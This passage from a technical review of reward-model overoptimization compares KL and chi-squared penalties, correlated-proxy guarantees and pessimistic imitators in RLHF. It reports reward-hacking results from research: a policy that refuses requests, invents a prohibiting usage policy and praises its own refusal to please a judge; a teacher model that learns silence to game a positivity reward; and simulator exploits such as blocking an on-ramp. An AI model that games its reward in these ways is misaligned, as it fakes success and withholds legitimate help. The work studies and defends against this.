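Gao and colleagues had already argued that independent noise could not explain their curves. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the gold reward would rise by a fixed fraction of every gain in the proxy reward, so it could never fall as the proxy reward rose. That fraction is the gold reward's variance divided by the proxy reward's variance. Gao and colleagues mainly blamed responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. An example is a reward model that has learned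 to favor longer answers and keeps favoring them after extra length stops improving them.

Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own measurements. The reward models they tested appear light-tailed, so they think overoptimization comes from dependence between error and quality, although they allow that OpenAI's models might have heavy-tailed errors. On this evidence, dependent errors are the more pressing problem for the KL penalty. Heavy tails are a further risk, but the evidence for them so far comes from deliberate attacks on reward models, not from ordinary responses.

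### Bounded rewards, better optima and the difficulty of the search

Designers can avoid catastrophic Goodhart by bounding the reward, as Kwa and colleagues point out. But the bound has to be close to the range of ordinary rewards. In the worked example, clipping rewards at 10,000 would still allow a reward gain of 10 for a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats. Some algorithms effectively impose a tight bound. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, no response's normalized reward can exceed 2.65, however extreme its original reward.

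Clipping can misspecify the reward when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid huge losses if its reward treated them the same as moderately large ones. Bounding the reward also does not address dependent errors. The judges used by Liu, Yu and colleagues could give scores no higher than 9, but the policies still overoptimized against them.

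Policies other than those in the proof can also have a high penalized objective. A policy could use 10 nats of KL divergence for better answers and another 0.01 for rare exploits. With a heavy-tailed reward, the penalized objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and Kwa and colleagues accept that the true reward might also grow. But developers could no longer use the value of the objective to tell a good policy from a bad one.

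Kwa and colleagues are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL at a fixed value, the method Ziegler and colleagues used. They argue informally that better answers and more extreme exploits then use up the same limited divergence. Once exploits provide most of the mean reward, making answers slightly worse leaves enough divergence to raise the reward much further. They also prove a related result for selecting responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean true reward of the selected responses approaches the average over all responses as t increases. When V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error has the 1/t² tail, the selected responses have a mean true reward of about 0.2 at t = 10 and 0.02 at t = 100.

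Training might also never find the extreme responses. Reinforcement learning depends on the responses that the policy samples, and a million samples from the reference policy have only a 1% chance of including a kind of response that occurs once in 100 million. This protection comes from limited sampling, not from the KL penalty, and it weakens as the policy's score improves if the extreme responses resemble less extreme ones. Under the 1/t² tail, one in 100 of the responses that score above 100 also scores above 1,000, so a policy that has learned to produce responses scoring above 100 will soon sample some that score above 1,000.

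In experiments with judges that reason before scoring, Liu, Yu and colleagues also saw an exploit emerge late in training. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. One policy, trained from an 8-billion-parameter model, had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and add a note praising the refusal. It scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. These runs are evidence that long training can find unusual exploits, but they had no KL penalty, so they do not show whether one would have prevented this exploit.

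## Stronger divergences and what they certify about the true reward

The KL certificate depends on a correction that developers can rarely estimate. Chi-squared divergence gives a guarantee that depends on the errors only through their variance under the reference policy, but it requires the trained policy to stay much closer to the reference than it does in most RLHF training.

### From the reference policy's errors to the trained policy's

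Let δ again be the proxy's overestimate of a response, s its standard deviation under π0, and u = π/π0. Training changes the mean overestimate by

E_π[δ] − E_π0[δ] = E_π0[(u − 1)(δ − E_π0[δ])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root mean squares. Here the first factor's root mean square is √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, and the second's is s. The mean overestimate therefore rises by at most s√χ², whatever the shape of the error distribution.

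KL has no such inequality. Suppose the proxy is right except on one class of responses, which it overrates by just enough to make the root-mean-square error 0.1. For each divergence, the table shows the highest mean error a policy can have when that divergence is at most 0.1.

| Probability of the class under π0 | Overestimate | Mean error, KL limit | Mean error, chi-squared limit |
|---|---|---|---|
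| 1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| One in a million | 100 | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| One in a billion | 3,162 | 21 | 0.03 |

As with rare behaviors, an error's rarity does little to limit its harm in a KL ball, so a rarer class with a larger error does more damage for the same KL. Even if the errors are bounded, making them rarer lowers the highest possible mean error much less under KL than under chi-squared.

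### A certificate from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this inequality into a guarantee about the true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation c (r in the paper) over the reference policy's behavior. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy does.

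Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their means under π0, and call the results a for the proxy and b for the true reward. Under π0, the difference a − c·b has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 + c² − 2c² = 1 − c². By Cauchy–Schwarz, its mean under π is at most √((1 − c²)χ²). Rearranging gives their Theorem 5.1:

true gain ≥ (1/c) · (proxy gain − √((1 − c²)χ²)).

The proxy gain cannot exceed √χ², so the certified gain is at most (1 − √(1 − c²))/c times √χ², which is half of √χ² for c = 0.8 and about 15% of it for c = 0.3. A worse proxy, with a smaller c, therefore lowers the maximum certified gain despite the factor 1/c.

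Laidlaw and colleagues also show that if a reward model's mean squared error is a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then c is at least 1 − ε. If the two rewards are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.8 means they agree on which of two responses is better about 80% of the time.

The next table applies the theorem to best-of-n on a single prompt, with a normally distributed proxy reward and c = 0.8. All gains are in standard deviations.

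| n | Proxy gain | Chi-squared | Certified true gain | True gain if jointly normal | Correlation needed for any certified gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.19 | 1.41 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31.3 | none | 1.87 | 0.91 |

The certificate peaks at small n because χ² grows roughly in proportion to n while the proxy gain grows very slowly. But the true reward can still rise when the certificate is void. If the proxy and true rewards are jointly normal, best-of-64 raises the true reward by 1.87 standard deviations, more than at any smaller n in the table. The theorem certifies nothing at n = 64 because some other true reward with the same correlation with the proxy would fall.

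The KL-optimal policy, πopt, does worse by this measure. At the KL of best-of-4, 0.64 nats, it has a slightly higher proxy gain of 1.13 but twice the chi-squared divergence. Its certified gain is 0.21. With c = 0.8 and a normal proxy, no policy has a certified gain above about 0.47.

The theorem also guarantees little at the divergences common in RLHF. Chi-squared is at least e^KL − 1, which is 402 at 6 nats, while a normally distributed proxy can gain at most 3.46 standard deviations at that KL. The certificate is therefore void unless c exceeds 0.985 at 6 nats, or 0.9995 at 10 nats.

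### The exact worst case

Theorem 5.1 gives a valid lower bound, but usually not the highest one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) calculates the exact minimum over all true rewards with correlation c. As in the guarantee for the KL penalty, an adversary chooses the reward.

The minimum follows from splitting the true reward into two parts, b = c·a + √(1 − c²)·e, where e has unit variance and no correlation with the proxy under π0. If the proxy gain is g, the first part contributes c·g. The adversary chooses e, but because e cannot vary along with the proxy, the adversary can only use the part of the policy's shift that the proxy does not explain. The mean of e can therefore fall no lower than −√(χ² − g²), and the worst case is

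true gain = c·g − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − g²).

For best-of-n, this raises the certified gain from 0.44 to 0.54 at n = 4 and barely changes it at n = 16. At n = 64, the worst case is a loss of 1.17. The true reward that produces this loss rises with the proxy until about 1.5 standard deviations above the proxy's mean, then falls steeply, just as extra length can improve an answer up to a point and then make it worse.

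The two formulas are positive in exactly the same cases, when g exceeds √((1 − c²)χ²). The exact formula therefore guarantees an improvement only when Theorem 5.1 does, but the improvement it guarantees can be much larger. Suppose an automatic check passes one in 1,000 of the reference policy's answers, equally many answers are correct, and 80% of those that pass are correct, so that c is about 0.8. Training then makes all passing answers more likely by the same factor until 90% of answers pass. Theorem 5.1 guarantees that about 45% of answers are correct, while the exact formula guarantees 72%, which is the true figure. The guarantee is this strong because the policy favors all passing answers equally. A policy that favors one kind of passing answer has a higher χ² for the same g, and the answers it favors may be incorrect ones that pass the check.

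Liu, Sun and Zheng also study a narrower adversary for cases where designers know the true reward is a weighted sum of certain features, such as commute time and acceleration. The worst-case weights then show which features a policy neglects.

### Occupancy measures and long tasks

Both results cover agents that take many steps, where the divergence has to compare the policies' occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. The policy's return is the mean reward over this distribution.

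Small changes to individual actions can add up to a large change in occupancy. For example, under one policy, an agent starts in a good state and at each step has a 1% chance of moving to a bad state it cannot leave. With γ = 0.99, it spends about half of its discounted time in the bad state. A second policy doubles the chance to 2%. Its KL divergence from the first is only 0.004 nats at each choice, but the agent now spends two-thirds of its discounted time in the bad state.

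Laidlaw and colleagues use this construction to show that penalties on action distributions can fail. Their result covers any penalty that is an increasing function of an f-divergence between the two policies' action distributions, where the divergence is averaged over steps. For each such penalty, they construct an environment with a correlated proxy in which some policy does better than the reference policy on the penalized objective but has less true reward.

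The averaging matters in this result. The discounted KL summed over the whole episode is 0.13 nats in the example, and by the data-processing inequality such a sum is never smaller than the KL between the occupancy measures. KL per token and KL per response differ in the same way. The sum still bounds only a KL divergence, so it cannot replace χ² in the theorem.

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The policy cannot affect which prompts arrive, so the two kinds of divergence are equal, and the theorem applies with χ² averaged over prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ when developers train models on multi-turn conversations or tasks that use tools.

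They compared the penalties in five environments with known reward hacks:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed, and cars learned to block an on-ramp so that highway traffic flowed freely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy omits the political cost of restrictions.
- In a simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy is the cost of insulin, while the true reward measures health.
- In the RLHF task, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy for one with 8 billion.
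- In a gridworld, a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered.

Estimating occupancy divergences requires a second network, which learns to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the penalty strength the paper reports as best for each method.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
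|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
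| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Penalizing divergence in occupancy instead of actions made a large difference in the glucose task, where action penalties failed to improve on the reference policy. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked similar to the reference action by action but left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Switching from KL to chi-squared made a clear difference only in the gridworld. In the pandemic task, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the occupancy of states alone.

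The difference in RLHF is small. Chi-squared reached 16.94 and KL 16.81, with a standard deviation across runs of 0.27 for KL. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the trained policy's win rate against the reference policy was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. But chi-squared was more reliable. One of the five KL runs collapsed to a win rate of 11.9%, while the worst chi-squared run had 52.0%. Chi-squared also beat the reference policy at penalty strengths spanning a factor of 100, while KL did so only at two neighboring strengths.

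These results do not test the certificate. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty strengths, which developers could not do, as Liu, Sun and Zheng point out. In three of the environments, the best strength for the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy was a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation, which the theorem recommends only for a correlation of 0.98. Laidlaw and colleagues also clipped the estimated ratios to keep training from crashing, which penalized the largest ratios less than the theorem requires.

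Liu, Sun and Zheng trained policies on their exact worst case in the same five environments. These policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and similar true rewards. Part of the improvement came from training the second network for longer, which reduced the time that policies spent in states the reference policy never visited. The adversary can make the reward in such states arbitrarily low, so the worst-case return is unbounded below for any policy that reaches them. The evaluation reported how common these states were but left out the episodes that reached them, so the reported worst cases exclude the behavior that the guarantee covers least.

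### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply chi-squared divergence to training on a fixed set of preference comparisons. DPO fits β log u to the comparisons as if it were the reward, where u is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), adds half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty, so it fits β(u + log u) instead. It also clips the differences in this quantity between responses to a fixed range. The logarithm is still needed because the best policy under chi-squared alone can give some responses zero probability, and the method could not recover their rewards from the policy.

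Replacing the KL penalty with the mixed penalty greatly reduces how much one response's probability can rise. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy, while the best policy under the mixed penalty can make it at most 1 + R/β times as likely. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11. The mixed penalty therefore limits the probability ratio without a separate constraint.

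The theory uses C = 1 + χ², the mean of u under a policy, to measure how well the data cover that policy. When C is large, say 1,000, the data contain few responses like the policy's typical ones. If the learned reward differences between reference responses have root-mean-square error ε, then by Cauchy–Schwarz the learned reward can overstate a policy's true reward by about ε√C. The penalty subtracts about βC/2, and the difference, ε√C − βC/2, is at most ε²/(2β) however far the policy moves. A KL penalty cannot offset the error this way because KL is at most log C, which grows far more slowly than √C.

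Huang and colleagues conclude that the true reward of a policy trained with χPO falls short of any comparison policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C measures how poorly the data cover the comparison policy and n is the number of preference comparisons. For DPO, C is instead measured for the worst-covered policy that the model can represent, so it may be enormous. A developer using χPO can therefore rely on matching any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover many others badly.

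They illustrate the difference with a case in which the data leave two rewards equally plausible. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5. It gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n). One rare answer is worth 1, while the other and all remaining answers are worth 0. There is a reasonable chance that neither rare answer appears in n comparisons, in which case the reward model may favor the wrong one.

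For n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time, while χPO gives it 0.5% of the time and almost always gives the safe answer. Raising β helps DPO only up to a point, since a larger β also keeps the policy closer to the reference policy's many worthless answers. With the best β for each method, DPO's reward is 0.030 below the safe answer's and χPO's is 0.003 below. DPO with an added supervised term, which Liu, Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024, fails on a similar example. Its guarantee requires a convex class of policies, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the class is also in it, and language models do not meet this condition.

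The guarantee for χPO also requires that the model class contain the optimal policy and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Its bound, like that of Liu, Lu and colleagues, grows exponentially with R. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The best β depends on quantities the developer does not know, and a default β gives a weaker bound, proportional to C/√n.

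They tested the method by training a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
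| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods are indistinguishable at the usual settings (first row). χPO tolerates overtraining and a weak penalty far better than DPO, but the comparison somewhat favors χPO, because the same β penalizes divergence more strongly in χPO and kept its policies at a lower KL. A developer who tunes DPO well would gain little on this task by switching to χPO. The conference version of the paper describes χPO as a "theoretical algorithm".

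### Collecting new comparisons

Coverage matters less if people can judge the policy's new responses during training. Wu and colleagues analyze this setting for a wide range of f-divergence penalties. One of their algorithms adds a bonus to responses with uncertain rewards, so that the policy produces them and people compare them. This is the opposite of the pessimism in χPO, and it works because new comparisons can correct an overestimate. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows only as log T for every divergence they cover.

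The choice of divergence affects the result through a constant, the largest value of 1/(u·f″(u)), where u is the probability ratio and f″ is the second derivative of f. This expression equals 1 for the usual KL penalty. For KL plus chi-squared it equals 1/(1 + 2u), which is always below 1. For KL in the opposite direction it equals u, so large ratios weaken the bound. The theorem does not cover plain chi-squared or total variation.

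However, Wu and colleagues bound the shortfall in the true reward minus the penalty, and they assume that the class of reward models contains the true reward. A strong penalty makes this objective easy to optimize even if the resulting policy hardly improves on the reference policy. They show that many penalties allow efficient learning from new comparisons, but not that any one of them protects better than the others against a proxy that stays wrong.

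### What the correlation leaves out

Nobody knows c in advance. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This tunes the method but doesn't estimate how good the proxy is. People can estimate that directly by scoring a sample of the reference policy's responses. When the rewards are roughly normal, 1,000 accurate scores are enough to estimate a correlation of 0.8 to within about 0.02.

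Rare, severe errors can make such an estimate badly misleading. In the earlier example of dependent errors, the proxy was exact except on a one-in-a-million class, which it scored at 8 when the true reward was −1. The correlation is 0.99996. At β = 0.5, Theorem 5.1 certifies the true gain of 0.36 if c is exact to five decimal places. But a sample of 10,000 responses would almost certainly miss the class, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the theorem would certify a gain of 5.28.

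Pooling many prompts can also inflate the correlation. If 90% of the variation in both rewards comes from some prompts being easier than others, the overall correlation can be 0.85 even though the two rewards have a correlation of −0.5 among the responses to each prompt. Training can change only the responses, so optimizing this proxy would make them worse. The theorem is still correct, because a proxy that varies so little within prompts cannot gain enough to make the certificate positive. But the overall correlation alone would mislead a developer, who should also measure the correlation within prompts.

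The guarantees also require absolute continuity, which matters more for agents than for text. An agent can reach situations that the reference policy never reaches, and χ² is then infinite, but a network that estimates the ratio from samples still returns a finite number. Liu, Sun and Zheng found no unvisited states in two of their environments, but they acknowledge that the network may have failed to detect them.

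A penalty this strong also limits useful new behavior. Suppose the reference policy finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty succeeds 96% of the time. Under the mixed penalty that χPO uses, the success rate cannot exceed 1.1%. As with a KL limit, lowering β to allow the proof also allows exploits that are equally rare under the reference policy.

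## When the reference model only imitates the behaviour one trusts

Every bound so far is relative to the reference policy, including the ceilings on a behavior that has probability q under that policy. Developers usually trust the reference only because it learned to imitate people, and they want to exclude behavior that those people would never show. But q is the imitator's probability of that behavior, which can be much higher than the people's.

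### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Let τ be the trusted policy, which is how the people themselves would respond, and let π0 be a model trained to imitate them. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two towns that are each within 1 km of a third are at most 2 km apart. KL divergence does not, as *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows with a two-outcome example. Suppose people never do X and the imitator does X once in 1,000 times. Then KL(τ||π0) is −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. A policy π identical to the imitator has zero KL from it, yet KL(π||τ) is infinite because π sometimes does X, which has zero probability under τ.

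The gap can also be large without being infinite. If people do X once in a billion times, a policy 1 nat from the imitator can do X 22% of the time, which puts it 4.05 nats from the people. In general,

KL(π||τ) = KL(π||π0) + E_π[log(π0/τ)].

The reference penalty limits only the first term on the right. The last term is large when the trained policy favors responses that the imitator gives more often than people do.

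Imitation training does little to limit that term. It minimizes the average of −log π0(y|x) over responses that people wrote, which equals KL(τ||π0) plus the entropy of τ, a constant. The term above is instead an average over the trained policy's responses. The imitation loss is large if the imitator gives low probability to something people do, but giving a total probability of m to things they never do adds only −log(1 − m) nats, or about m when m is small. Small errors per token also add up, and an imitator whose loss over a whole response is 1 nat above the minimum could give up to 63% of its probability to responses that no person would write.

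### Why more data hardly helps

Cohen and colleagues study the best imitator in theory, a Bayesian predictor that includes every computable rule for how the people might act. This method is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Each rule is written as a program, and a program n bits long starts with weight 2^−n. Each observed action raises the weights of the programs that predicted it well, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of theirs.

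An imitator that considers only two rules shows the difficulty. Its data come from a driver who has never driven in snow. Under the "careful" rule, the driver always drives slowly. Under the "speeding" rule, the driver drives slowly until the first snowfall and speeds from then on. The careful rule starts with a weight of 0.999 and the speeding rule with 0.001. A million slow miles on dry roads leave these weights unchanged, because both rules predict slow driving there. When snow first falls, the imitator gives speeding a probability of 0.1%, even if the real driver would never speed. A policy that speeds from then on has a KL divergence from the imitator of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, for its first action. Later actions add nothing, because the imitator puts all its weight on the speeding rule once it has seen one instance of speeding.

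In Theorem 1, the pursuit of reward takes the place of speeding. Take any event that has just happened for the first time, and any target below the highest expected reward attainable. Some policy exceeds the target from then on, and its total KL divergence from the imitator is less than Δ log 2 nats. Here Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the reward function, the event and a number that encodes the target, plus a constant for the code that connects them. (The paper states a bound about twice as large, but its proof gives this one.)

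The proof pairs every program in the mixture with a modified program that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then searches for a policy that beats the target. The modified program is at most Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Data from before the event cannot change that ratio, because both programs make the same predictions until then. When the event happens, at least a 2^−Δ share of the mixture's weight is therefore on programs that predict reward-seeking. The imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, so the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's never exceeds Δ log 2.

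With Δ = 20 bits, the ratio can reach about a million while the KL divergence stays below 13.9 nats. A strict ratio bound or a chi-squared limit could therefore exclude a policy that a moderate KL budget allows.

The bound does not depend on what the people would have done or on how long the task continues. More data helps only by making simple events less likely to be new, and does so extremely slowly. Reaching the trillionth time step, for example, is a new event that takes few bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can also copy the imitator exactly until such an event, using none of its KL budget before then.

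A predictor that is uncertain about what people would do in snow need not be equally uncertain about what earns reward there, because goals often carry over to new situations better than habits do. Arriving safely, for example, is still a success in snow. However, the theorem measures reward by the predictor's own forecasts, which could be wrong. Cohen and colleagues also assume, rather than prove, that the high-reward policy is harmful. Their reason is that designers add a KL limit because they do not trust the reward at its maximum.

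In practice, the size of Δ matters more. A budget of 10 nats is 14.4 bits, or less than two bytes. The constant alone has to cover a program that searches over plans and implements Bayes' rule. Cohen and colleagues call the constant small but give no figure, and it could easily exceed 14.4 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a budget of 10 nats is unsafe, though it does show that developers can't count on more human data to make a much larger budget safe.

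Limiting total variation would be worse than limiting KL divergence, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that, under a limit on total variation, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy reward. If a policy raised the probability of any other action, moving some of that increase to an optimal one would improve the reward without increasing the distance. An optimal action can be one that people never take, and a finite limit on KL divergence from a perfect copy would exclude it.

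### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model trained only to predict text. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning adjusted the teacher's side. A separate classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

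The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as is common in RLHF. Either the reward overwhelmed the penalty once the policy found a good strategy, or the policy never started to learn. They then built a network that keeps the whole episode's KL divergence within a budget, and raised the budget gradually to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. They kept three runs at each budget, after discarding a fourth run at 10 nats that earned much less reward.

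With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so many silent exchanges within the 256 tokens collect many rewards. The policy used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After those, Mixtral also predicted empty turns, so staying silent added very little divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more exchanges. With a budget of 10 nats, it used almost the entire budget on moving toward silence and succeeded only part of the time.

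GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, and the table shows how often it chose the teacher with the larger budget. The 95% margins of error are between two and five percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against untrained Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against untrained Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

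Doubling the episode to 512 tokens with the same total budget halves the KL allowed per token, but after retraining, empty turns were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20 nats. Once the policy has switched to silence, a longer episode only adds more silence, so a low average KL per token does not show that the policy still behaves like its reference.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the policy had moved further from people than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". Their guess is plausible, but nobody can calculate how likely such a conversation is among the people who wrote the training text.

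The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can use a small budget to switch an imitator permanently to a simple behavior. It doesn't test whether policies with near-maximal reward are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. It also covers only one model, one scenario and one obviously crude reward. The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that no computer can run. Mixtral is not a Bayesian predictor, although its training objective is the one a Bayesian would choose. Cohen and colleagues argue that the theorem is still relevant because better predictors may resemble the ideal more closely.

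### An imitator that underestimates

If the imitator never gave a response more probability than people do, the extra term in the identity for KL(π||τ) could not be positive. A limit on KL from the imitator would then be at least as strict as the same limit on KL from the people. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already designed an imitator with this property in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, and Cohen and colleagues propose using it as the reference.

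This pessimistic imitator ranks its models of the person by their current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do. In the driver example, it keeps both rules if α = 0.0001. When snow falls, one rule gives zero probability to speeding and the other to driving slowly, so the imitator always asks. With α = 0.01, it would drop the speeding rule and drive slowly without asking.

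The guarantee requires that the true model of the person be among those considered. If that model starts with weight w, it stays in the retained set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator gives each action at most the probability the person would. Any policy at finite KL from this reference therefore gives zero probability to anything the person would never do. The optimizer must also be able to decline to act, because every policy that always acts may exceed the KL budget.

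Asking for help becomes rarer with experience. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, over unlimited time, is at most

A · α^−3 · (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of possible actions. In their toy example, an imitator learns to send restaurant preferences for three clients, using 531,441 possible models and α = 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 times. Only about three-eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so it asked in about 4% of those cases, and no client left because of bad recommendations. With equal starting weights, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50. The actual cost was tiny by comparison, but the proof cannot promise anything useful about how often a realistic system would ask.

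Choosing α is also difficult because it should be a few orders of magnitude below w, which developers don't know. A smaller α retains more models, so the imitator asks for help more often. Long text is especially likely to require help. If the retained models disagree enough to leave 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, the imitator has a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 tokens without it.

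Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the retained set, but they hesitate to recommend this where failures could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a related, practical algorithm. It draws a response from one of k models, chosen at random, and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average over all k models. After R rejections it returns no answer. For any set of unsafe responses, the algorithm's probability of producing one is at most R times the average for the s safest models, and nobody has to identify those models. If two safe models each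 produce unsafe responses once in a million times, then s = 2 and R = 10 give a limit of one in 100,000. The algorithm requires only sampling and probability calculations, which language models allow. The drawback is again disagreement, because even harmless language models may assign such different probabilities to long responses that the algorithm almost always returns no answer.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar pessimism to individual actions. They look for a theory that is plausible given the data and predicts a high chance of harm. They prove that, for independent observations and after enough data, this theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability, provided the true theory has some starting weight and the plausibility of each theory is calculated accurately. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues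 (2026), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, improve on earlier theory about asking for help. Their agent transfers what it learns between similar situations, and both its number of questions and its total shortfall in reward grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are irreversible. None of these three methods trains a language model against a pessimistic reference, so the remedy remains untested in that setting.

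### Faults that the penalty preserves

A reference can also simply be worse than the people it imitates, and a tight penalty then keeps the policy from improving. The KL-optimal policy divides the reference's odds of a fault by exp(g/β), where g is the reward that the fault loses. If the reference shows the fault in 99% of its responses and g = 1, the fault remains in 97% of them at β = 1 and in 0.4% at β = 0.1. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) describes a severe case in simulated robots. The reference policies gave a normal distribution over movements, and in unfamiliar situations, networks fitted to the demonstrations predicted poor movements with very small standard deviations. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the KL divergence is the squared difference in means divided by twice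 the variance. A standard deviation ten times too small therefore makes the penalty for departing from a bad movement 100 times too large.

Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a reference whose uncertainty grows away from the demonstrations, which is the opposite of pessimism. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) give another reason to want such a reference. A policy that copies observed frequencies can give zero probability to an action that the demonstrator sometimes takes but did not take in the data. They construct tasks in which, with fewer than 50 demonstrations, there is at least an even chance that no policy restricted to the copied actions comes within 0.001 of the demonstrator's reward. Their method spreads probability more widely where demonstrations are scarce, and it made later reinforcement learning more effective on robots. A pessimistic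 imitator withholds probability in those places, so a developer who uses one gives up some of the exploration that lets reinforcement learning improve on the demonstrators.

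## Why a penalty averaged over training prompts does not bind on new ones

A good reference policy helps only on prompts where something keeps the trained policy close to it. The reference penalty limits only the average, over training prompts, of

k(x) = KL(π(·|x)||π0(·|x)),

which is the divergence on a single prompt x. Write D for the distribution of training prompts and D′ for the distribution in deployment.

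### A policy with zero penalty

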